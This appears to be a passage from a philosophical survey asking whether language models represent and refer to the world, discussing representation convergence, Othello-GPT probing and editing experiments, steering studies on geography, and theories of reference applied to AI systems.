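*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances among vectors in one become more like those in the other. It suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named this hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest reading, on which the models come to share a statistical summary of what generates their data, from a stronger one, on which they are recovering the structure of reality. They argue that a match between models can't support the stronger reading by itself, because it doesn't show what either model's states represent.

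The main evidence came from 1,024 images on Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten images that the vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with the language model. The score for image *i* is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share:

score(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) and B(i) are the two lists, each of length *k* = 10. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share two neighbours, the score is 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, so the two lists typically shared one or two neighbours out of ten. This is well above chance, but the models are still far from having a common representation.

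*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that most of the evidence was observational and coarse. The choice of measure also raised doubts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a "very weak trend" with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities instead of lists of neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can appear more similar for reasons that have nothing to do with shared structure. CKA gives higher scores to longer vectors, even when they contain only random numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, this is the best of 768 attempts, and deeper models get more attempts. The remedy resembles the shuffled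 colours:

1. Pair each caption with a random image, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers.
2. Do this many times, and let *c* be a score that at most 5% of the shuffled versions exceed.
3. Treat *c* as the new zero, so that a score *s* becomes (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if *s* is below *c*.

With a cutoff of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's CKA score and its ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are converging on which things are near one another, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the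 more general point that the original hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, whereas sharing neighbours is one of the weakest.

### How fine the match is

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours match closely. With only 1,024 images in the collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. If an image shows a red sports car from the side and the collection contains one other car, that car will probably be the nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car seen from the side, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

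Enlarging the collection to 15 million images lowered the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but two identical representations would agree in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The match between images and text remained stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the total. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was agreement about fairly broad categories.

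Longer descriptions didn't solve the problem. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, but the match between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another on how to order images within a category, and so did vision models, but the two kinds of model ordered them differently. Because each kind was consistent, the details of its ordering were not just noise.

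Evidence conflicts on whether better language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original images and found that recent ones no longer followed this trend when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions are partly responsible. Using careful descriptions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's match with vision and its score on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 using the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than the length. They found no significant correlation with scores on mathematical problems.

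In the same study, vision and language models scored above 0.3 on the better captions, higher than some models trained to match images with text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These collections had only 1,024 images each, so the results restore the trend but don't address Koepke and colleagues' point about detail.

Size and ability also can't be the whole explanation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters matched vision models better than a language model about 660 times its size, scoring 0.184 to the larger model's 0.154. The small model wasn't trained to predict the next token, which the paper calls "a remarkably inefficient use of scale" for this purpose. The small model's training text also came from images on the web, which may have helped because such text often describes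 visible things.

The most favourable recent result comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which assigns each word the vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it, and does the same for a vision model's categories. A single rotation mostly lines up the two sets of vectors. Rotations preserve distances, so this is a stronger kind of agreement than sharing neighbours. The result is compatible with the negative ones because a single vector for each word or category leaves out differences within a category, such as those between one car and another, which the models represent differently.

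A match between categories might be enough for Søgaard, since he needs to connect "coconut" with coconuts in general rather than with a particular photograph. But finding the connection from structure alone is harder. Koepke and colleagues note that methods for matching pictures to words without labelled pairs have worked in experiments with 100 categories, but don't scale to realistic collections.

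### Text that mirrors the world

One explanation for why a model trained only on text matches the world is that the text does too. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so "Lima" probably occurs with the name of its port, Callao, more often than with the name of a distant town of the same size. We can count how often each pair of names occurs together and treat frequent pairs as close. A standard technique called *multidimensional scaling* then arranges the names as points to fit those distances, which produces a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite several studies that recovered the positions of cities with simple methods like this, though the correlations were fairly weak and the studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities. One study found the geography of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, and that structure could not have come from real places.

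Methods much simpler than a large language model also reproduce most of BERT's result for colours. Abdou and colleagues counted which words occur within three words of each colour term, and these counts alone gave a τ of 0.17. A method called fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23, almost the same as BERT's 0.24. Abdou and colleagues nevertheless describe large language models as markedly better than simple counts.

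Williams warns that a model may correspond to the world without representing it, for either of two reasons. The correspondence may be a coincidence, though the shuffled labels and unseen examples make that unlikely for colours and cities. Or the model may correspond to something else that has the same structure as the world. If the model matches the text and the text matches the world, the model's match with the world may be a by-product, like the metro map's match with the cables beside the track.

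Cases in which text reflects the world less closely support this explanation. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death" matched the perceived colours less well. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this is because people talk about warm colours more efficiently, since the objects that matter to us are more often warm-coloured. They also cite earlier studies in which language models and simpler word vectors captured encyclopedic facts better than perceptual features, as one would expect if people seldom write down what everyone can see.

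However, a match that arises through text doesn't show that the model represents only text. We learn about dogs through images on the retina, but we don't conclude that our beliefs are about those images. Abdou and colleagues point out that people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colours are similar. They presumably learnt much of this through language, yet it is natural to say that they know something about colours, and not just about colour words.

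On Shea's account, the match that matters is the one that explains the system's success. Suppose many websites copy a mistake that puts a town on the wrong bank of a river. In pretraining, a model that repeated the mistake would predict those pages better than a model that placed the town correctly, because matching the text is what helps with that task. The second model would be more useful to someone who wanted directions to the town.

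## Whether models use these correspondences

A model's map of cities can explain why the model succeeds only if the map affects its output. This is true whether the map matches the world or only the text. A successful probe doesn't show whether the map has this effect.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways in which a feature that a probe can read might have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model receives a list of moves in a board game, and a probe reads the position of the pieces from the model's activations. The activations might contain only the moves, and the probe might have learnt the rules and be computing the position from them. Or the model might track the position in one part of its activations, while the probe reads it from another part that the model does not use.

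Researchers can rule out both possibilities with an intervention. They change the numbers that the probe relies on until the probe outputs a different position. If the model's next move suits the new position, the model was using those numbers.

### Harding's criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents some feature:

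1. *Information.* The pattern carries information about the feature.
2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The pattern can represent the feature wrongly.

A probe tests the first criterion and an intervention tests the second. Millière and Buckner describe how to look for evidence of the third. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, the model may have misrepresented the subject. Researchers can then shift the activations until the probe reads "singular", without changing other information. If the model now produces a singular verb, the wrong number in its activations probably caused the mistake. Millière and Buckner add that this test presupposes a theory of what the activations are supposed to represent, because without one "plural" would not count as an error.

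*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but leaves out the third. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so tests for representation don't need to mention error. This seems reasonable for tests, because a state could be capable of error without ever being wrong. But a theory of content still has to allow for error, or it will face the disjunction problem again.

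### Learning Othello from lists of moves

The best-known attempt to apply such tests uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" does not record these changes.

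In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists, which they generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicated that the tokens stood for squares, which squares were neighbours or what the rules were. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterward.

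Memorization can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening move. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. This comparison bears on Goldstein and Levinstein's first worry. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, so if the probe could easily work out the board from that information, it should have done better on the untrained copy. This isn't conclusive, though, because training might have made the list of moves easier for the probe to read.

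### Editing the board

Suppose it is Black's turn, C4 is empty, D4 has a white disc and E4 has a black one. Black can play at C4, because this traps the disc at D4. If we turn the disc at D4 black, there is nothing left to trap in that row, and C4 should become illegal unless another line makes it legal. Li and colleagues made changes of this kind in the model's activations while leaving the list of moves alone. They repeatedly adjusted an activation *x* as follows:

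x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α controls the size of each step. Each step moves *x* in the direction that brings the reading closer to that board.

They had to do this at several layers in a row. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at one layer and the next layer restored it, but the change lasted once they repeated the edit at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that several layers write to and read from. Editing one layer still had some effect, but controlling the model's moves may require changing the represented board everywhere the model reads it.

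To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the model's most probable moves. They then counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Across 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that at least 94% of cases had no errors after the edit.

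They also tested 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and on these the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learnt which moves usually follow such a board, because no game in its training data led to one. This suggests that it works out legal moves from the states of the squares.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model's encoding of the board was not linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white.

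The same black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. A probe for black discs would therefore have to use one direction in the activations on odd turns and another on even turns, which a single weighted sum can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of disc colour, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6% at the best layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison with stricter baselines and got 74.5% and 98.6%. It found that knowing where players had placed discs was enough to explain the 74.5% but not the 98.6%.

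A low probe score may therefore only show that researchers looked for the wrong feature. People see black and white discs, but the rules are the same for both players, so it is at least as sensible to describe the discs as "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto models.

The linear code also made editing easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations at each layer. The table compares the results with those of Li and colleagues. Every score measures the model's moves against the altered board.

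| Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edits after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

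Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learnt similar features of the board, and that all seven reached up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. It does cover more models, but similarity between models doesn't show that any of them uses these features.

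*MetaOthello* (2026) illustrates why similarity is a poor guide to what a model uses. It studied models trained on games with different rules and compared the directions that probes found for the board in each game. For one pair of games, the directions were only moderately similar, yet the probe for ordinary Othello could edit boards in the other game about as well as that game's own probe.

### A board or a collection of shortcuts

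If Othello-GPT always computed legal moves from its internal representation of the board, it should compute the board first. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read every square correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

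They suggest that the model uses shortcuts late in the game, when few empty squares are left and most of them are likely to be legal. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. But editing the board late in the game still changed the model's moves (last row of the table), so the model seems to use the board alongside the shortcuts.

Millière and Buckner report further research suggesting that Othello-GPT has no single, consistent method even for tracking the board. It appears to use a "bag of heuristics", made up of many local rules, some of which conflict. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its internal board and then using it to predict moves. These descriptions are compatible, because many imperfect rules could produce a board that later layers use. However, Shea requires a system to treat the relation among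 its vehicles the same way wherever it occurs. If the model handles neighbouring squares differently in different parts of the board, it is less clear that it exploits one relation.

Rules that are reliable on average can also fail badly in particular cases. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess models against opponents designed to expose their mistakes, starting from 1,000 openings taken from each model's training games. For most of the models, at least one opponent exposed a mistake nearly every time. A representation can contain many errors and still be a representation, but an average score on ordinary games may not reveal how many it contains.

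Another doubt is that the edits show the model using the state of each square, whereas structural similarity concerns the relations among squares. Millière and Buckner think that the edits also show sensitivity to these relations. A good reason to agree is that the effect of changing D4 depends on what is at C4 and E4. But Shea also requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how the system reacts to them. Li and colleagues found a candidate for such a relation when they plotted the weights of their probes and saw that the vectors for the squares roughly formed a grid. Changing a disc's colour doesn't test whether the model uses this arrangement. A test would have to change the arrangement of the vectors and leave the discs unchanged.

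Othello also offers a natural test of Harding's third criterion. A player with no legal move has to pass and the opponent moves again, but the list of moves doesn't record the pass. *How High Is 0.6?* found that Othello-GPT predicted a legal move 99.94% of the time overall but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. Perhaps the model sometimes gets the turn wrong and swaps "mine" and "yours". If so, swapping them back should correct its moves, which would be evidence of a misrepresentation that no experimenter caused.

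### From countries to capitals

Othello-GPT learnt a small, closed world from perfectly regular data. Williams applies Shea's requirements of sensitivity and success to models trained on ordinary text by asking whether a model's later processing responds to the relation among its internal states (*causal sensitivity*) and whether the model does better because that relation matches something outside it (*success relevance*). He points out that intervening on single activations isn't enough to establish even causal sensitivity, because a model might respond to each activation without responding to how they are related.

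He finds a more promising case in a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a question with an example, roughly "The capital of France is Paris. What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then extracted this vector and added it while the model processed other prompts. This changed the answer from "China" to "Beijing" in one case and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu" in another.

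The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others, it made the right city more probable, but not enough to become the answer. It failed less often for some other relations, such as between a verb and its past tense.

Williams suggests that the model may calculate the difference between its vectors for France and Paris and apply the same difference to Poland. It would then be using a relation among its internal states, much as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. He describes this as speculative. The added vector might instead work as a general instruction to name the capital, with later layers looking up each capital separately. In that case, the model would be using something more like a list of pairs than a map. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by changing the difference between "France" and "Paris" in the example and checking whether the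 answer for Poland changes to match.

### Moving cities on the map

A 2023 study by Chen, Gan and colleagues, *More than Correlation*, comes closer to the second question. As Williams describes it, they trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. While a model processed the name of a city, such as Tokyo, they moved its activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. They then asked the model to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

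Moving the activations away from the true coordinates made the answers much worse, and moving them closer produced a small but statistically significant improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the models were already doing about as well as they could. We would expect this pattern if the models used the map, but a large enough disturbance in any direction might also make the answers worse. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence than its size suggests, since random damage should rarely help.

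Researchers can test whether an edit's effect comes from general damage to the model by comparing the edit with a random one of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) did this in experiments on which language a model writes in. The model's activations had 2,048 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one under study. If only the chosen direction has the predicted effect, disturbing the activations by that amount isn't enough to explain the effect.

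More recent studies have found models using spatial information in other ways. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified three directions in models' activations that correspond to the dimensions of space. Pushing the activations along these directions succeeded in changing how the models described the positions of objects, for example from "left of" to "right of", 74.3% of the time. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) replaced spatial information in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which shifted the model's answers towards ones that fit the new layout. But the information was fragile, and the model mostly used different features for different spatial tasks, whereas a rat's place cells are more like a single map that it can use for many purposes.

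Training may influence whether a model develops such a map. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small models to navigate grids. A model trained to predict the steps of random walks developed its own coordinates and, by its middle layers, no longer relied on the list of past directions. Models trained only to produce efficient routes to a goal relied on that list at every layer. Training on random walks seems to have encouraged the model to form a map, as exploration presumably does in rats.

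A model may contain an accurate map without using it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used a linear probe to predict the coordinates of intersections in Manhattan and got an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained model. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the model uses this map. Its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate feature, a "goal compass".

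Researchers have also begun to trace how larger models reach their answers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work that found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that it uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. This is strong evidence that the features affect the model's answers and are not tied to particular words. It doesn't by itself show that the model uses relations among the features because they match relations in the world.

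### Separating the world from the text

Othello can't show whether a model uses a match with the world or only a match with the text, because every list of moves in the training data obeyed the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are like a grammar, with legal moves as its correct sentences. To tell the two kinds of match apart, we need cases in which the text and the world differ.

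Williams proposes looking at capitals. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with Abuja. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Find a layer where the relations among the activations roughly match both the real pairs of countries and capitals and the pairs that occur together most often in text.
2. Adjust the activations to improve the match with the real capitals, and measure how much better the model performs.
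3. Improve the match with the most frequent pairs instead, and compare the results.
4. Weaken each match in turn and compare the damage.

If the model relies on the match with real capitals, improving that match should raise performance more, and weakening it should lower performance more. Performance has to mean success at the model's own task. For a model with only pretraining, that task is predicting probable text, but post-training can change it to giving correct answers.

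When Williams published his proposal in 2025, the available experiments had only partly tested whether models use these correspondences. Chen and colleagues had strengthened and weakened the match with real places, but not a rival match with patterns in text. They had also scored the answers by whether they were true, although their models had been trained only to predict text.

The comparison may be hard to interpret because text has more than one kind of structure. Sydney may occur near "Australia" more often than Canberra does, but the most likely word after "The capital of Australia is" is probably still "Canberra". If the experiment favoured the real capitals, a sceptic could say that the model was using this more specific pattern. A better case would be one where most direct statements are wrong, like the copied mistake about the town on the river.

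Even if a model with only pretraining succeeds by repeating such a mistake, it could still use the truth to produce it. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a country's real capital and then work out what that person would say instead. If so, weakening the model's correspondence with the real capitals should make it worse at predicting the person's mistakes.

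## What the states of AI systems are causally connected to

A model can use the real capitals to work out someone's mistakes about them only if the real capitals have somehow affected the model. If it has only processed text, any connection between its states and Canberra runs through people who wrote about Canberra. The causal link that shaped the model's weights (the *training link*) is easy to confuse with the one that triggers an activation when someone uses the model (the *run-time link*).

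In 1997 Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to the city now called Astana, and people wrote differently about both cities afterwards, so a model trained on later text would have different weights from one trained on earlier text. But if a country moves its capital after a model's training ends, the weights don't change. A question about the capital then produces the same activations as before, because activations depend only on the weights and the prompt. Similarly, the word "coconut" triggers the "coconut" activation in a text-only model whether or not there is a coconut near the person typing.

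### From coconuts to weights

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the training link as a chain. Things in the world affect what people perceive and do, which affects what they write. Their writing becomes training data, and training adjusts the weights to fit it.

The step from text to weights is the easiest to state exactly. Suppose a training text contains "Paris is the capital of France", and the model has so far processed everything except the last word. It gives "France" a probability of 0.60, "Texas" 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.30. Let L measure how badly the model predicted the next token, and let z_v be the score that the model gave token v before converting its scores into probabilities. Then:

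∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − t_v

Here p(v) is the probability the model gave to v, and t_v is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The result is −0.40 for "France" and +0.10 for "Texas". Training changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces L, raising the score for "France" and lowering the rest. If France had a different capital, people would have written a different sentence, and the same formula would have changed the weights differently. The weights therefore depend on a fact about France, even though the model's input was only text.

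Williams raises a problem for the idea that such a chain carries information. A model's state may correlate with the word "coconut", and the word with coconuts, but people often use words for things that are absent, such as a coconut they ate last year or one in a story. If a coconut is in view only two of every hundred times someone types the word, the model's state is very poor evidence that one is there.

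This is a good objection to saying that the activation signals the presence of a coconut. It is weaker against the claim that the weights carry information about what coconuts are like, since someone describing last year's coconut will usually still call it hard and brown. But people also describe unicorns consistently, so patterns in the text may not distinguish a word that has a referent from one that doesn't. The difference is at the start of the causal chain that led to the text, which included real coconuts but no real unicorns.

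In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the objection that the causal chain between language models and the world is too long. They reply that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books, diagrams, instruments and what others tell them. They concede that language models depend on such intermediaries for everything, which is a substantial difference from people.

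Physicists and archaeologists can also correct their beliefs with new evidence, by running the detector again or reopening a trench. A text-only model with fixed weights has had no new link to ancient Troy since its training, unless someone describes a new discovery in a prompt. People who have only read about Troy are in a similar position until they read something else, and we still say that they have beliefs about Troy.

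### Words that keep their reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a word's history can be enough to give it a referent. They imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The message is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

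Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him comes from one mistaken sentence he just read. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, but it actually refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and call it a beech, they have said something false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because of how other speakers have used it, including experts they defer to.

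Now suppose that a language model trained on the sentence Luke read prints that Peano proved the theorem. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. They offer no decisive argument that it does, but they reply to two reasons for doubt:

- *Inference.* Perhaps speakers must be able to draw some ordinary inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That should be no obstacle for language models, because connections between words are what they learn best.
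- *Intention.* Perhaps speakers must intend to refer. They can't need to intend the person who fits their beliefs, because Luke would fail that test. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Whether a language model can have one is left open, with a warning not to demand more of models than of children.

They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the outside is a screen of text. He learns to converse, and most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case shows that sensory isolation need not prevent reference. It helps less with the question of intention, because Izzy is a human who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out.

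Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers, which is important for original intentionality. If someone photocopies Luke's message, the name on the copy still refers to Peano, but no state of the photocopier is about him. A language model does much more than copy, since it composes new sentences. Still, a word's history could give the word a referent without giving one to the activations that produced it.

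### Which Paris?

A word can also have several histories. "Paris" is the name of the French capital and of a town in Texas, and a model's training data contains text about both. Rhee argues that theories based on the history of words don't explain how a model selects the right referent in a given context. His own account uses *referential profiles*, which are structured sets of ways of using an expression, including what people infer from it, what they contrast it with and which statements they correct. The activations for "Paris" should lead to continuations that suit the French city after a mention of the Louvre and the Texan town after a mention of Dallas.

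The causal link through training then connects the word with both places, and the link through the prompt determines which connection guides the output. Rhee concludes that language models may have a form of reference that is "derivative" because it comes from human practice through language.

Profiles help to explain how the same token can be about different places. But a profile is a pattern of relations and, like the robot's grid, can't by itself determine which place it is about. A profile is about the French capital because people who dealt with that city produced the text. This limit on what profiles can explain is consistent with Rhee's view, since he accepts that people's dealings with the world are the source of grounding.

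*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is more sceptical of these histories. It criticizes the philosopher Steffen Koch's argument that a chatbot's names inherit their referents from the training text, as Luke's do from what he reads. According to the essay, training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. The essay compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which does not amount to taking part in a conversation with Kant.

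The essay nevertheless holds that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to produce true answers, and that a thermostat's temperature display can be true for the same reason. The essay also describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, even though no employee had him in mind. The purposes of the bank and its customers make this possible.

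Comparing training to counting the "and"s in Kant's books seems wrong. If Kant had defended the opposite conclusions with the same number of "and"s, the count would be the same, but a model trained on those books would answer questions about Kant differently. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, although it quotes ChatGPT's explanation that such answers repeat public documentation and don't come from introspection.

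The essay's main point holds despite these objections, because being causally affected by a text is not the same as taking up a name from another speaker. The designers' purpose may explain why a chatbot's output is supposed to be true, but it can't fully explain whom its names refer to, because the designers have never heard of most of those people. In the bank's case, "Samuel" refers to the father because he filled in the form, whereas what makes a chatbot's name refer to one person rather than another presumably has to come from the training text or the prompt.

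### Lucie's credit score

The main example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network trained on millions of old cases in which human assessors had scored people's creditworthiness. When Lucie applies for a mortgage, the network processes about 100,000 numbers describing her finances and social media activity and outputs a credit score of 550. What makes this score about Lucie?

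Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, that a body of information is about its *dominant causal source*. If most of the important data came from Lucie and a few entries came from another customer's file, the score is still about Lucie, and those entries are errors about her. Alternatively, the score could mean only that *someone* with all these characteristics is a high risk. But with so much data, some of it is likely to be wrong, and then the description might fit nobody.

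Their definition speaks of information given to the system "in the training stage", which is puzzling because Lucie's data arrived only when she applied. The example works better if we separate two causal links. SmartCredit's training on old cases connects its scores with credit risk, and the data it receives at run time connects this score with Lucie. Collins also distinguished picking out a thing from attributing a property to it, but he explained attribution by structure, whereas here both have a causal history.

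The dominant source can change. In Evans's example, a boy nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later a stranger arrives whom the villagers take for him. At first their thoughts of "Turnip" are about the boy, but as they continue to deal with the stranger, the name comes to refer to the stranger. Cappelen and Dever imagine a similar case in which a system that assesses the American economy comes to rely mainly on data from California. They favour the interpretation that gives interpreters the most knowledge, so on their view, whether the system's reports are then about California or the whole country depends partly on what its users care about.

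A bank or an economist can sensibly interpret a system's output this way. But if the users' interests determine which source is dominant, this doesn't explain original intentionality.

### Cameras and robot arms

A photograph can shorten the causal chain between an object and a model's internal state. When someone gives an image-and-text model a photograph of a coconut, that coconut caused the pattern of light that the camera recorded, and the image triggers an activation in the model. The run-time link can therefore single out one particular coconut, even if nobody has ever written about it. The disjunction problem remains, because a plastic coconut might trigger the same activation. The distance problem also remains, because the activation might represent only a pattern of pixels.

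Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't necessarily let the objects around the robot affect the model's states either. Suppose the model turns "pick up the cup" into a series of commands, and a separate controller carries them out. If the robot drops the cup and the model gets no feedback, the cup affects the controller's states but not the model's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such arrangements with newer *vision-language-action* models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these on combinations of images, language, readings of the robot's own bodily state, action sequences and task descriptions, so the models learn perception and action together. In such a system, a cup's position can affect the image, then the activations, then the arm's movement, which can change the cup's position.

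The same sorts of things, such as cups and tables, now shape the weights during training and trigger the activations at run time. This answers the objection that only words reach the model. It doesn't settle whether a given state represents the cup or an image of it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that having a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for settling that.

### Agents that read live data

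Software can have up-to-date links to the world without a body. Lockdown, another imaginary system from Cappelen and Dever, uses data on weather, crime and disease to judge whether it is safe to go outdoors. Albert runs it in Oslo and gets "safe", while Beth runs it in Stockholm and gets "unsafe". Both answers can be correct because they are about different cities. If both copies have the same weights, the training link can't explain the difference, so it must come from how each copy is used.

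But "how it is being used" could refer to the data the system reads or to Albert's location and purpose. Suppose a fault makes Albert's copy read the data for Stockholm. If the data determine what "unsafe" is about, the answer is about Stockholm and is true. If Albert's location and purpose determine it, the answer is about Oslo and may be false. Albert will stay at home either way. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many questions of this kind have no settled answer yet, and that people will settle them by developing habits of interpretation. The fault is easier to describe, though, if we say that the system was supposed to report on Oslo.

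A system that continues to learn makes the two links harder to separate, because new inputs keep changing its weights. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that adjusts its own categories as it processes data from new patients. Eventually its output contradicts many of the diagnoses it was trained on. It may have become better at detecting cancer, it may now detect a more useful medical category that only partly overlaps with cancer, or it may have drifted towards a meaningless collection of blood measurements. In each case, knowing how the training began doesn't tell us whether the output is still about cancer.

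Many current agents combine a language model with search, stored notes and tools that run code or operate a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. It could be the language model, a component that makes plans, the temporary state of the whole system, or a cycle of tool use over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

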